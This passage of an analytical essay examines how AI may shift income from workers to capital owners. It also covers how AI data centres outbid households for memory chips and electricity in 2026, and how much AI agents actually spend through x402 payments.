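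Wages therefore have a ceiling, even though output can grow indefinitely. Suppose that $A$ is 1, all workers together are worth 60 units of compute, and computers supply another 40. Output is 100, and workers get 60% of it. If computers supply 240 units, output rises to 300, but workers still get 60, or 20%. If computers supply 5,940 units, workers' share falls to 1%. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's compute could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations per second. Even on a high estimate of the brain's computing power, ten billion people would supply only about $10^{28}$, so the labour share would be practically zero.

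Yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could leave together, produce what they used to produce without any AI, and have more than they were earning in the wider economy. In a competitive economy, people would take that opportunity, or employers would have to match it. On this reasoning, the workers in the example could not end up with 40 units after starting with 60.

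Restrepo himself points out that the argument works only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers who left to produce on their own would also need land, energy and machines, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would probably make such resources more plentiful, and that even if it didn't, total income from wages and these resources would still rise. But people who own none of these resources could still become poorer. A tenant farmer whose wages fell while rents rose would be poorer, even if farmers and landlords together were richer.

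The result also describes workers as a group, and how individual workers fare depends largely on whether compute or good algorithms are scarcer. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition, although some workers' wages dip for a while. If compute is plentiful, each new algorithm can replace people as soon as it works. Wages then jump up or down, and workers' wages fall when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

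So the model predicts that workers would fall behind the owners of compute, who would receive almost all income, and that some workers would be worse off than before. Restrepo suggests using the gains to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

### When nobody buys what the machines can make

In Restrepo's model, the economy always sells everything it can produce, so in the worked example owners must build 82 units' worth of things. If owners still want to build only 23, firms can't sell 200 units, so they cut production, which lowers everybody's income and therefore their savings. Production stops falling only when savings, which are 41% of income, have fallen to 23 units. Output is then 56, little more than half what it was before AI, even though the economy's capacity has doubled.

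*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* presents a similar model. People consume a basic amount $k$ whatever their income, plus a fraction $m$ of each dollar they receive, and nobody invests the rest. Output then settles at

$$Y=\frac{k}{1-m}$$

If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, a labour share of 60% makes the average 62 cents. When $k$, the spending that doesn't depend on income, is 38, output is 100. If AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%, the average falls to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise $k$ only to 40, because people already have most of the basic things they want. Output falls to about 52.

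In a version with investment, the owners' savings could in principle pay for new machines. But to keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half. Interest rates might need to fall very far to make that many projects worthwhile, and they may not be able to. If they can't, output drops to about 37.

Imas, who wrote the essay, doubts that AI will shrink the economy. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to collapse almost completely, and rich people would have to run out of things to want. People did not know they wanted air conditioning or video games before these existed, and AI may bring new luxuries such as treatments that extend life. Governments would also probably step in before things got that bad. Imas recommends a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend and gives them shares they cannot sell, so that people without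 wages still own some capital.

Too little saving could also hurt the economy. The essay describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages for retirement. When software replaces workers, the young earn less and save less, so the economy gradually runs short of physical capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level, while wages drop by a quarter. When people save a much larger fraction of their income, the same technology makes them permanently better off.

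These models differ on what happens to the money that workers no longer receive. If the new recipients spend it or invest it in building things, the economy can keep growing while workers fall behind. If they try to save more than anyone wants to invest, output shrinks. Automation alone doesn't guarantee either outcome, and for now firms seem to have plenty to build. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, report that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres.

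### Why firms might automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain why firms might not stop laying people off before they run out of customers. Suppose an employee earns $1,000 a week and an AI system can do the job for $300, saving the employer $700 a week. The employee makes up 30% of the lost wages from other work or benefits, so their income falls by $700 a week. If they would have spent half of that on the industry's products, the industry loses $350 a week in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the employer loses only $50 of this, and its rivals lose the other $300.

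The layoff is worth $650 a week to the employer that makes it, but only $350 to the seven firms together. Each new job is harder to automate than the last, so every firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs as much as the layoff is worth to it. With these numbers, the firms replace nearly twice as many workers as would maximise their combined profits. They would do so even if they knew this, because a firm that held back would still lose sales when its rivals laid people off. Both workers and owners end up worse off than if all the firms had automated less.

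More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A firm with no rivals would bear all of them and automate less. If laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse, and firms would automate too little.

The basic version of the model makes the strong assumptions that owners spend nothing on the industry's products and that wages do not adjust. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax both assumptions and conclude that the problem gets smaller but remains. In the basic version, each firm also produces the same amount however many people it employs, and sells all of it. The lost demand therefore lowers prices and profits, and people who still have an income can buy more than before. This is a serious problem for laid-off workers and shareholders, but the economy doesn't produce any less.

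Of the remedies examined, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the firms' incentives. A universal basic income does not, because everyone gets the same payment whether or not a firm lays off more people. But the payment would still let people buy things, so anyone who mainly worries that firms will stop serving ordinary households has good reason to want a basic income, even if it does nothing to slow automation.

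Output can also fall for reasons other than weak demand. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only employer and the only seller. Capital is fixed, and the workers own none of it and will not work below a minimum wage. With the paper's parameters, the firm at first makes about 96 units of output, pays about 44 in wages and keeps about 52 before the cost of capital. When AI lets the same capital make 60 units without any workers, the firm increases its profit by laying everyone off and keeping all 60, but output drops by nearly 40%. If the technology keeps improving, output eventually passes its old level.

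Barkan stresses the lack of competition, but the fixed supply of capital and the minimum wage seem to matter at least as much. With the same parameters, competing firms would also stop hiring at about this point, because capital would earn more on its own than alongside workers at the lowest wage they would accept. Restrepo's argument about wages has a gap here, because Barkan's workers can't go back to producing what they used to. They would need capital that is now more profitable without them.

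### What has happened to American workers so far

The US labour share fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A year earlier it was 53.8%, as Fortune (2026) reported. At that pace, it would take about thirty years to reach the 20% in the worked example.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. In an interview for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco argues that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

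The Bureau's other figures also look more like a relative loss than an absolute one. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4% and hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. Workers got a smaller share of what they produced but could buy slightly more with an hour's pay. Total hours worked have grown about 0.4% a year since late 2019, and they would probably be falling if AI were replacing people on a large scale.

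Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, while hours worked stayed flat. The early stages of mass automation might look roughly like this, but figures for a single quarter are very noisy. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

Some employers do attribute layoffs to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. They also report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and that AI was among the main reasons given in over half of these cases. But a company that hired too many people or has weak sales has an obvious motive to blame AI. Even if AI caused all of these layoffs, 100,000 jobs is a very small fraction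 of American employment.

Stronger evidence may come from particular groups of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as an early sign that AI is hurting entry-level workers most. A firm can automate junior roles without firing anyone, by hiring fewer graduates. This could go on for some time before it had much effect on total national spending, because young workers earn relatively little.

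The amount of AI labour that firms could buy is growing very quickly. Li and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The estimate measures running time, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

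Li and Bye calculate that this hardware could bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. They do not know whether there will be enough demand. Customers would have to cut other spending, with payroll an obvious candidate, or earn the money by producing more. If there is enough compute for hundreds of millions of agents, workers are protected mainly by AI's inability to do many parts of their jobs. Restrepo expects sudden changes in wages under these conditions, so the figures up to now, which show little disruption, may be a poor guide to the next few years.

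### What richer households buy

If job loss moves money from workers to owners, it matters how much human work goes into the things owners buy. Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, studied this using spending records from 91,894 American households between 1980 and 2015. For each product, he calculated what share of the price went to wages, including wages at suppliers of parts and materials. College tuition, for instance, pays mostly for people's work, while an electricity bill pays largely for equipment and fuel.

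In every decade, richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. The gap between households at the 90th and 10th percentiles of income was 6 to 8 percentage points. If $100 moved from a poor household to a rich one, and both spent all their money, workers would receive about $6 to $8 more in wages.

But owners typically do not spend all the income they gain. Suppose a worker loses $100 and an owner gains it, and the worker spends 95% of income while the owner spends 50%, as in the worked example. If wages make up 54% of the price of what the worker buys and 61% of the price of what the owner buys, other workers lose about $51 in wages from the worker's reduced spending and gain about $31 from the owner's added spending. The owner's savings could make up the difference if they paid for something that people had to build, but would do much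 less for workers if they went mainly to chips from an automated factory.

Hubmer estimates that the taste for labour-intensive goods fully offset the effect of cheaper machines until the early 1980s, because Americans spent more on these goods as they got richer. This kept the labour share roughly stable. Then the price of equipment and software began to fall about twice as fast, and firms replaced labour faster than rising incomes could create demand for it. Between 1982 and 2007, the labour share fell by 5.3 percentage points, with the largest declines in goods that need a lot of equipment. The journal version of the paper, Hubmer (2023), comes to the same conclusion.

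Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, offer a related explanation for why labour kept a large share of income through centuries of automation. In their model, as people get richer they shift their spending to more sophisticated goods, which still take a lot of labour to make because firms have not yet learned to automate more of the work. Labour could keep its large share with AI only if there is always something new that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

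The effect Hubmer found helps workers less when the extra money goes to a few people. Most of the effect came from growth in average incomes. Rising inequality also raised the labour share, but contributed at most a tenth as much. Demand for human work will therefore grow much more if everyone gets richer than if owners get much richer and everyone else's income stays the same.

Rich people's reasons for buying labour-intensive services could change too. In *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, Mazzolari and Ragusa studied services that replace work people would otherwise do at home, such as cleaning and childcare. Highly skilled workers spend more of their budgets on these services because their time is more valuable. They estimate that this may explain about a third of the growth in low-skill service jobs for people without degrees in the 1990s. A lawyer who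 hires a cleaner to bill another hour would have less reason to do so once AI had taken over the legal work. Someone who lives on dividends might still hire a cleaner, or might buy a robot instead.

Displacement alone therefore moves spending from one group of people to another, and from consumption to investment. Some of the money will return to workers through jobs in restaurants, private tutoring and construction. The rest can lead firms to make more luxuries and industrial equipment, and new products will tend to follow that spending, as Jaravel found in ordinary shops. In the worked example, workers' share of what the economy makes falls from 57% to 19%, even though people own everything in it. If AI systems later held their own money, they would enter a market in which most households already accounted for very little spending.

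## Memory chips and electricity: data centres against households

In late 2026, people who want a cheap phone are in much the same position as the families on the cold housing estate. Every phone contains memory chips, and companies building AI data centres want the same factories to make memory for them and can pay more. Nobody had to lose a job for this to happen, because the new buyers brought a lot of money to a market where supply could barely grow.

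### Two kinds of memory

Phones, laptops and servers keep the data they are working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. For long-term storage they use a different chip, called NAND flash. AI processors work through data faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it, so manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking several layers of DRAM and placing the stack right beside the processor. Naji, in *Total Recall*, a report from the investment bank William Blair, says HBM's connection to the processor is 16 times as wide as an ordinary memory channel, which lets much more data cross at once.

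Both kinds of chip are cut from wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, but HBM takes far more wafer for the same amount of storage. The American manufacturer Micron put the ratio at three to one in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) and said it would increase with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 it was already more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026). HBM needs more wafer mainly because the wiring that runs up through the stack takes space on every layer, and because one faulty layer can ruin all the others.

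Suppose a factory can get either 300 units of ordinary memory or 100 units of HBM from a wafer. If ordinary memory sells for $5 a unit and HBM for $25, the wafer brings in $1,500 as ordinary memory and $2,500 as HBM. Ignoring the extra cost of stacking, the factory will switch to HBM. Each wafer it switches removes 300 units from the ordinary market and adds only 100 to the HBM market, so the price of ordinary memory rises. At about $8.33 a unit, both uses of the wafer bring in the same amount and the switching stops. Phone makers can still buy memory, but they have to pay as much for a wafer's worth as the data centres do.

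### Advance orders and the end of Crucial

*AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites reports that OpenAI reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. That was a ceiling on future purchases, and OpenAI was not yet using nearly that much. But Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, so other buyers had few other suppliers to turn to. SK Hynix had reportedly sold everything it would make in 2026.

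Average DRAM inventory fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Micron to End Crucial Consumer Memory by Feb 2026* (2025).

On 3 December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory and storage directly to consumers for 29 years. Most of Crucial's customers were people who built or upgraded their own computers. Micron (2025) said that the growth of AI data centres had caused a surge in demand, and that closing Crucial would improve supply for "our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". It planned to stop shipping Crucial products to shops in February 2026.

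This is a very direct example of a seller dropping consumers to serve buyers who run AI, but the change is smaller than it sounds. Micron kept selling memory to companies that make phones and PCs, and the mobile and client unit that serves them brought in $4.3 billion that quarter, 31% of Micron's revenue. Consumers lost a brand and a way to buy its memory separately, but most of the Micron memory they owned had probably come inside a device.

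In that quarter, Micron reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 66% in the unit that serves large cloud companies. The margin was 54% in its mobile and client unit, slightly more than the 51% in its other data-centre unit. So consumer memory was not a bad business, but Micron seems to have cared more about where sales would grow and about keeping customers who were ready to sign multi-year contracts.

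Micron's company-wide gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the client business earned 88% but was the only unit that shipped less memory than before. Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Micron expects higher HBM prices to narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM has become the more profitable of the two.

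That is roughly what the wafer example predicts, and not necessarily a reason for Micron to switch back to consumers. The price of ordinary memory rises until the remaining buyers pay as much as data centres would, and everyone else stops buying. A seller then earns a very high margin on fewer sales. The price can even rise above that level for a while, because Micron has already promised most of its HBM for 2027 to particular customers and cannot simply make something else. Data-centre operators also buy a lot of ordinary DRAM for their servers.

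### Phones and PCs in 2026

DRAM makers' revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. That works out to an average price about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, reports a similar rise of about 350% in phone makers' memory costs.

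This took a while to reach the shops. IDC counted 4.1% fewer smartphone shipments in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026) and 6.7% fewer in the second (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). In the third quarter, shipments fell 22%, the largest fall on record. IDC now expects manufacturers to ship about 1.09 billion phones in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025. It expects PC shipments of 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005.

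People who buy cheap phones bear nearly all of the expected drop in phone shipments. According to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026), IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to roughly 180 million in 2027. That drop of about 350 million is larger than the drop in the whole market, so shipments of phones over $200 would rise slightly, though some of these will be phones that used to sell for about $190.

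Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Suppose a $100 phone contains $20 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory becomes four and a half times as expensive, the cheap phone costs $70 more to make, which is 70% of its old price, and the expensive one costs $210 more, which is 21%. Manufacturers had been selling about 171 million phones a year for under $100, but Popal and Jeronimo (2026) concluded in February that such phones had become permanently uneconomical. They expected the steepest fall in shipments, 20.6%, in the Middle East and Africa.

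*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall in 2027 by 2.8% for Apple and 15.8% for Android phones. Apple's customers can mostly afford to pay more. Poorer phone buyers have in effect lost out on memory twice, first to data centres and then to richer phone buyers competing for what is left.

IDC also expects the average price of a phone to rise 28.7% in 2026 and a further 16.5% in 2027, to $682. These averages overstate how much more a particular phone will cost. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $800, the average is $475. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $800, although the shop hasn't raised any prices. IDC forecasts that every major brand will raise its prices by 10% to 30%, which is a better guide to what somebody replacing the same model will pay.

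IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) blames both the memory shortage and the war between the United States and Iran for the decline, and does not separate their effects. Counterpoint Research's *2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (2026) treats the memory shortage as the main cause, and traces it to manufacturers moving capacity to HBM and server memory. IDC's forecast of the 2026 decline rose from 12.9% in February to 13.9% in May and 16.7% in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026), then fell to 14% by December.

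Some of the loss is also a delay. IDC reports that many people are keeping their old phones for longer. That is a nuisance for them, but it is worse for people who were about to buy their first phone. The shortage affects much more than phones. In June 2026, according to CSIS, trade associations for carmakers, telecoms companies, retailers and medical device makers asked the US government to address it.

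### How much of the memory goes to data centres

Published estimates differ largely because they count different things. According to CSIS, data centres are projected to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. That figure covers all data centres, including those that handle email and online shopping, and CSIS does not say whether it measures output by storage capacity or by dollar value.

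Gangwar reports an IDC estimate that supply agreements and AI orders have tied up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity. This figure counts commitments rather than deliveries, and it excludes what ordinary data centres buy without a long-term agreement, so the two estimates could easily both be right.

Calculated from the revenues that Park reports, Micron's two data-centre units brought in about 63% of its revenue in the quarter to August 2026, up from 56% in the quarter to November 2025, while the mobile and client unit's share fell from 31% to 24%. These figures cover only one company, and they depend on prices as well as on how much memory each unit shipped.

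Data centres of all kinds probably take more than half of the world's memory, and AI alone may take around half. A growing share of resources going to machines is one of the signs Korinek suggests watching for (see "Whether an economy could run without human buyers").

### How a data centre gets into a household's electricity bill

A household can pay more for electricity without buying anything different or seeing a rival bid. Its bill covers the energy, the wires and, in many places, capacity, which means paying power plants to be available when demand is highest.

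The clearest example is PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. PJM forecasts the highest demand for a future year, adds a safety margin, and holds an auction in which power plants offer to be available. It accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them.

Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts of capacity and can get it for $50 per megawatt per day. Then data centres add five gigawatts of demand, and the only remaining capacity costs $270. That price now applies to all 105 gigawatts, so the annual cost rises from about $1.8 billion to about $10.3 billion. Data centres use less than 5% of the capacity, so other customers pay most of the increase.

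PJM's actual prices followed a similar path. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It then reached PJM's cap for the years beginning June 2026 and June 2027, at $329.17 and $333.44. A household that needs 2.5 kilowatts at the peak would account for about $26 a year at the 2024 price and $246 at the 2025 price. In New Jersey, typical electricity bills rose by between 17% and 20% in June 2025, and the state's regulator attributed most of the increase to the auction.

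Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for PJM's markets, estimates that the three expensive auctions would have cost $23.1 billion less without data centres, about half of the $47.2 billion total. The estimate includes data centres that companies had announced but not yet built, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects. The rest of the total has other causes. For example, old plants had closed, and PJM had become stricter about how much it relied on gas plants in cold weather.

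Connecting data centres to the grid can also raise households' electricity bills. When a utility builds a power line and a substation for a data centre, regulators often let it recover the cost from all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' filings in seven PJM states and found $4.3 billion of such connection costs in 2024 that households and other businesses would help to pay.

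### When more demand makes electricity cheaper

A new data centre can also lower other people's bills, because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year for its wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If connecting it adds $100 million a year to the fixed cost, the charge falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the charge rises to about 11.7 cents. In this example, other customers gain as long as the data centre adds less than $200 million a year.

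Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and the price after inflation fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by about a cent. In California, demand shrank slightly and the price rose by more than 6 cents.

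Comparing states cannot fully show what caused what. Cheap electricity attracts data centres, and California's prices rose for local reasons, such as the cost of preventing and paying for wildfires. The figures also stop in 2024, just before the high prices from the PJM auctions reached people's bills.

I see no real contradiction between these findings and PJM's. If a grid has plants and wires to spare, a new customer helps to pay for them. Once that spare capacity is used up, the utility has to build more or bid for scarce supply to serve the next customer. Virginia's legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reached a similar conclusion in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). They found that data centres were then paying their fair share of costs, but expected further growth to add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation,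 because the new power stations and lines would be so expensive.

### The votes of November 2026

A family that can't outbid a data centre may still be able to vote against it. On 3 November 2026, voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents worried about air pollution and water as well as electricity bills. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

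These votes give some support to the reply in *How to Count AIs* that people could use political power to make up for lost economic power. Voters who had little influence over the market got what they wanted in almost every place where they could vote on the matter.

But a town can only decide what happens within its borders. If a company builds its data centre 200 miles away on the same grid, the town avoids the noise and water use but still pays the same price for capacity. Regulators can do more about bills. In 2025, Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, whether or not they used it. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13.

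The supply of memory chips is even harder to control by voting than the supply of electricity. Someone in Nairobi who can no longer find a $90 phone in the shops has no vote on what Micron makes in Idaho or Samsung makes in South Korea.

### Who is paying, and for what

Companies bought the chips, and no AI system owned any of the money they spent. The chips are inputs to AI, so demand for them is derived demand. Deloitte expects the large cloud companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026, over twice what they had planned in January, with roughly 30% of their data-centre investment going to memory. Much of the money comes from people and firms that pay for advertising, cloud computing and online shopping, and the rest comes from shareholders and lenders who hope to get it back.

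The case is good evidence for the first step of the argument, because sellers quickly shifted towards the buyers with more money. It is also good evidence that people can lose in absolute terms while an industry booms, if they need something scarce that the industry also needs. It is little evidence for or against the third step, in which money passes to AI systems, because all of this could have happened without a fall in people's total purchasing power.

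Some of the memory supports services that people use, such as a chatbot that helps with homework or a program that reads medical scans. A person who pays more for a phone because of AI demand may also use it to talk to AI systems. Deloitte attributes the demand for memory to both running AI models and training new ones. Running a model serves someone now, while companies train new models in the hope that someone will pay for them later. Total spending figures do not separate the two uses, and the same servers can often do either.

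If $1 trillion worth of equipment lasts five years, customers need to pay about $200 billion a year to cover it, or about $25 for every person on Earth, before electricity, staff or profit. If the companies spend as much every year, the annual bill grows to $1 trillion, or about $120 per person. Li and Bye estimate that AI hardware could earn well above this at current prices if there are enough customers.

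Some of the demand is for chips and power that nobody is using yet. According to TechSpot, data-centre operators have sometimes bought chips before they had the power or buildings to run them. More than half of the power requests in AEP Ohio's territory disappeared once applicants had to pay for the power they requested. Buyers who fear a shortage tend to order early and order extra, which makes the shortage worse. Households can therefore lose out to orders for chips or power that are never used to provide a service.

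If customers don't come, the investors will lose money and chip orders will stop. AI owners that bought chips for their own projects would not need customers.

### Whether new factories will undo the shift

High prices are already paying for new factories. Deloitte expects the three largest memory makers to raise their combined investment by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027. Past shortages usually pushed prices up for only 12 to 18 months. Supply will take longer to catch up this time because a new memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production. In December 2025, Micron expected its first new factory in Idaho to start producing wafers in mid-2027 and a second to be running by the end of 2028, with a New York factory to follow in 2030 or later.

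IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, while Deloitte does not expect much new supply until 2029 or 2030. Even then, according to TechSpot, much of the new capacity will go to AI and server customers because manufacturers can earn more from them. IDC forecasts that phone shipments will rise 3.1% and PC shipments 4% in 2028, which would still leave phone shipments more than a fifth below their 2025 level.

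Past slumps have also made manufacturers cautious. TrendForce relays a report that they feared building too much capacity, in case AI demand slowed and left them with chips they could not sell. If that happened, memory would probably get much cheaper, and the people who had been outbid would benefit from factories that data centres had paid for. But IDC does not expect PC sales to recover quickly even if AI demand cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now*).

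If demand from AI keeps growing, new memory factories may only keep pace with it. In late 2025, Micron forecast that sales of HBM would grow by about 40% a year until 2028, and expected the whole industry's shipments of DRAM to grow by only about 20% in 2026. Factories can eventually make enough memory for both phones and data centres if buyers stop raising their orders for long enough. This makes memory unlike land, and electricity is somewhere in between. People can build more power stations, but each needs fuel or a site, a connection to the grid, and neighbours who will accept it.

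## AI agents that spend money today

Some AI systems now make purchases themselves. An AI agent, a system that can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, may choose a product, accept the price and pay. The money nearly always comes from a person or firm, which makes the system a proxy agent. In a few experiments, people have given a language model a shop or cryptocurrency wallet that was nominally its own.

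### Four Uber rides

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched agents called Muse and Dots, which can order food, book trips and shop online for their users. Hardly anyone seems to use agents for this so far. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collected figures from three companies' calls with investors. In the week of Halloween, outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, or about one in 635,000 of the 320 million rides and deliveries Uber handled. The head of the delivery company DoorDash put its total from agents at "maybe several hundred orders" since the agents started running. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number from agents "very non-material".

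The companies give different explanations. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order a meal, so an agent can't save them much time. Airbnb's customers take much longer to book, but Chesky said 80% of travellers like researching their trips. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software, thinks shoppers don't yet trust agents with their card details or their choices.

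These explanations are plausible, but Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are also building AI tools, and would probably rather have customers in their own apps than in Meta's. Some of those tools are doing well. Uber Eats customers can have AI fill their basket from a photo of a handwritten grocery list, and these baskets are about twice the average size. People may be happy to let AI handle a tedious purchase in an app they already use.

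Muse and Dots were also only about two months old, so the figures are weak evidence of how people will shop in 2030. But they show that in autumn 2026, a company selling rides, dinners or holidays had almost nothing to gain by putting agents ahead of human customers.

### Programs that pay other programs

Agents make far more purchases when the seller is also a program. The best-documented system for such purchases is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web error code that engineers defined in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

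Suppose an agent is writing a report on shipping costs and needs today's freight rates. It requests them from a server, which replies with a price of two cents. The agent signs a payment from its wallet, an account on a public blockchain. A go-between called a facilitator posts the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the server sends the data. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital token whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar. On a purchase this small, a card fee could exceed the price of the data.

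*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. Software had made about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, by mid-2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. Typically, a developer puts an allowance in a wallet, and the agent spends it without asking anyone to approve each purchase. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, which suggests that developers now set up wallets for jobs they want done immediately.

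The agents mostly buy things that help them finish a task. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which draws on the same Chainalysis report, the largest category is the use of AI models, followed by data and search. An agent that gets stuck might pay for help from a more capable model, or for a program to check its code for security flaws.

Businesses can also limit what their agents spend. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) describes a service that Amazon's cloud division opened to all its customers in August. A developer sets a budget and an expiry time for each session, and the software checks every payment against the budget before signing it. Also in August, the expense-management company Ramp opened x402 wallets to more than 70,000 business customers, according to Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402*. The number of firms using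 the wallets is probably far lower.

AI agents still spend very little. FintecDaily puts total x402 payments across all blockchains at a little over $50 million. The large cloud companies are expected to invest about 20,000 times as much in 2026 alone.

### How many of the payments come from agents

Even $50 million is probably much too high, because faking x402 payments costs almost nothing. The facilitator covers the network fee, and anyone can open as many wallets as they like. Someone could put a dollar in each of 1,000 wallets, use them all to pay a shop they also own, return the $1,000 to the wallets, and do it again the next day. The blockchain would record thousands of sales even though nobody had bought anything.

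In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and tried to find out how much of this was fake trading. The usual signs were little help, because real agents also make huge numbers of small, identical, automatic payments. The researchers instead checked whether the money ever left the group of wallets it came from.

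In 21% of payments, a wallet had paid itself or the money had gone round a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, for instance because the same unusual source had funded them. Only the remaining 15% reached someone outside any group that Ling and colleagues could identify. The closed loops accounted for 54% of the money, so at most $20.3 million could have been independent trade. Only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue.

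That leaves a very wide range. The lower figure misses any seller outside the catalogue, as EconoTimes points out. The linked wallets may not be fraudulent, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers and moves money between them could look much the same. But Ling and colleagues make a good case against using the number of payments to measure adoption. Facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments, so anyone with that much to spend could produce the same count.

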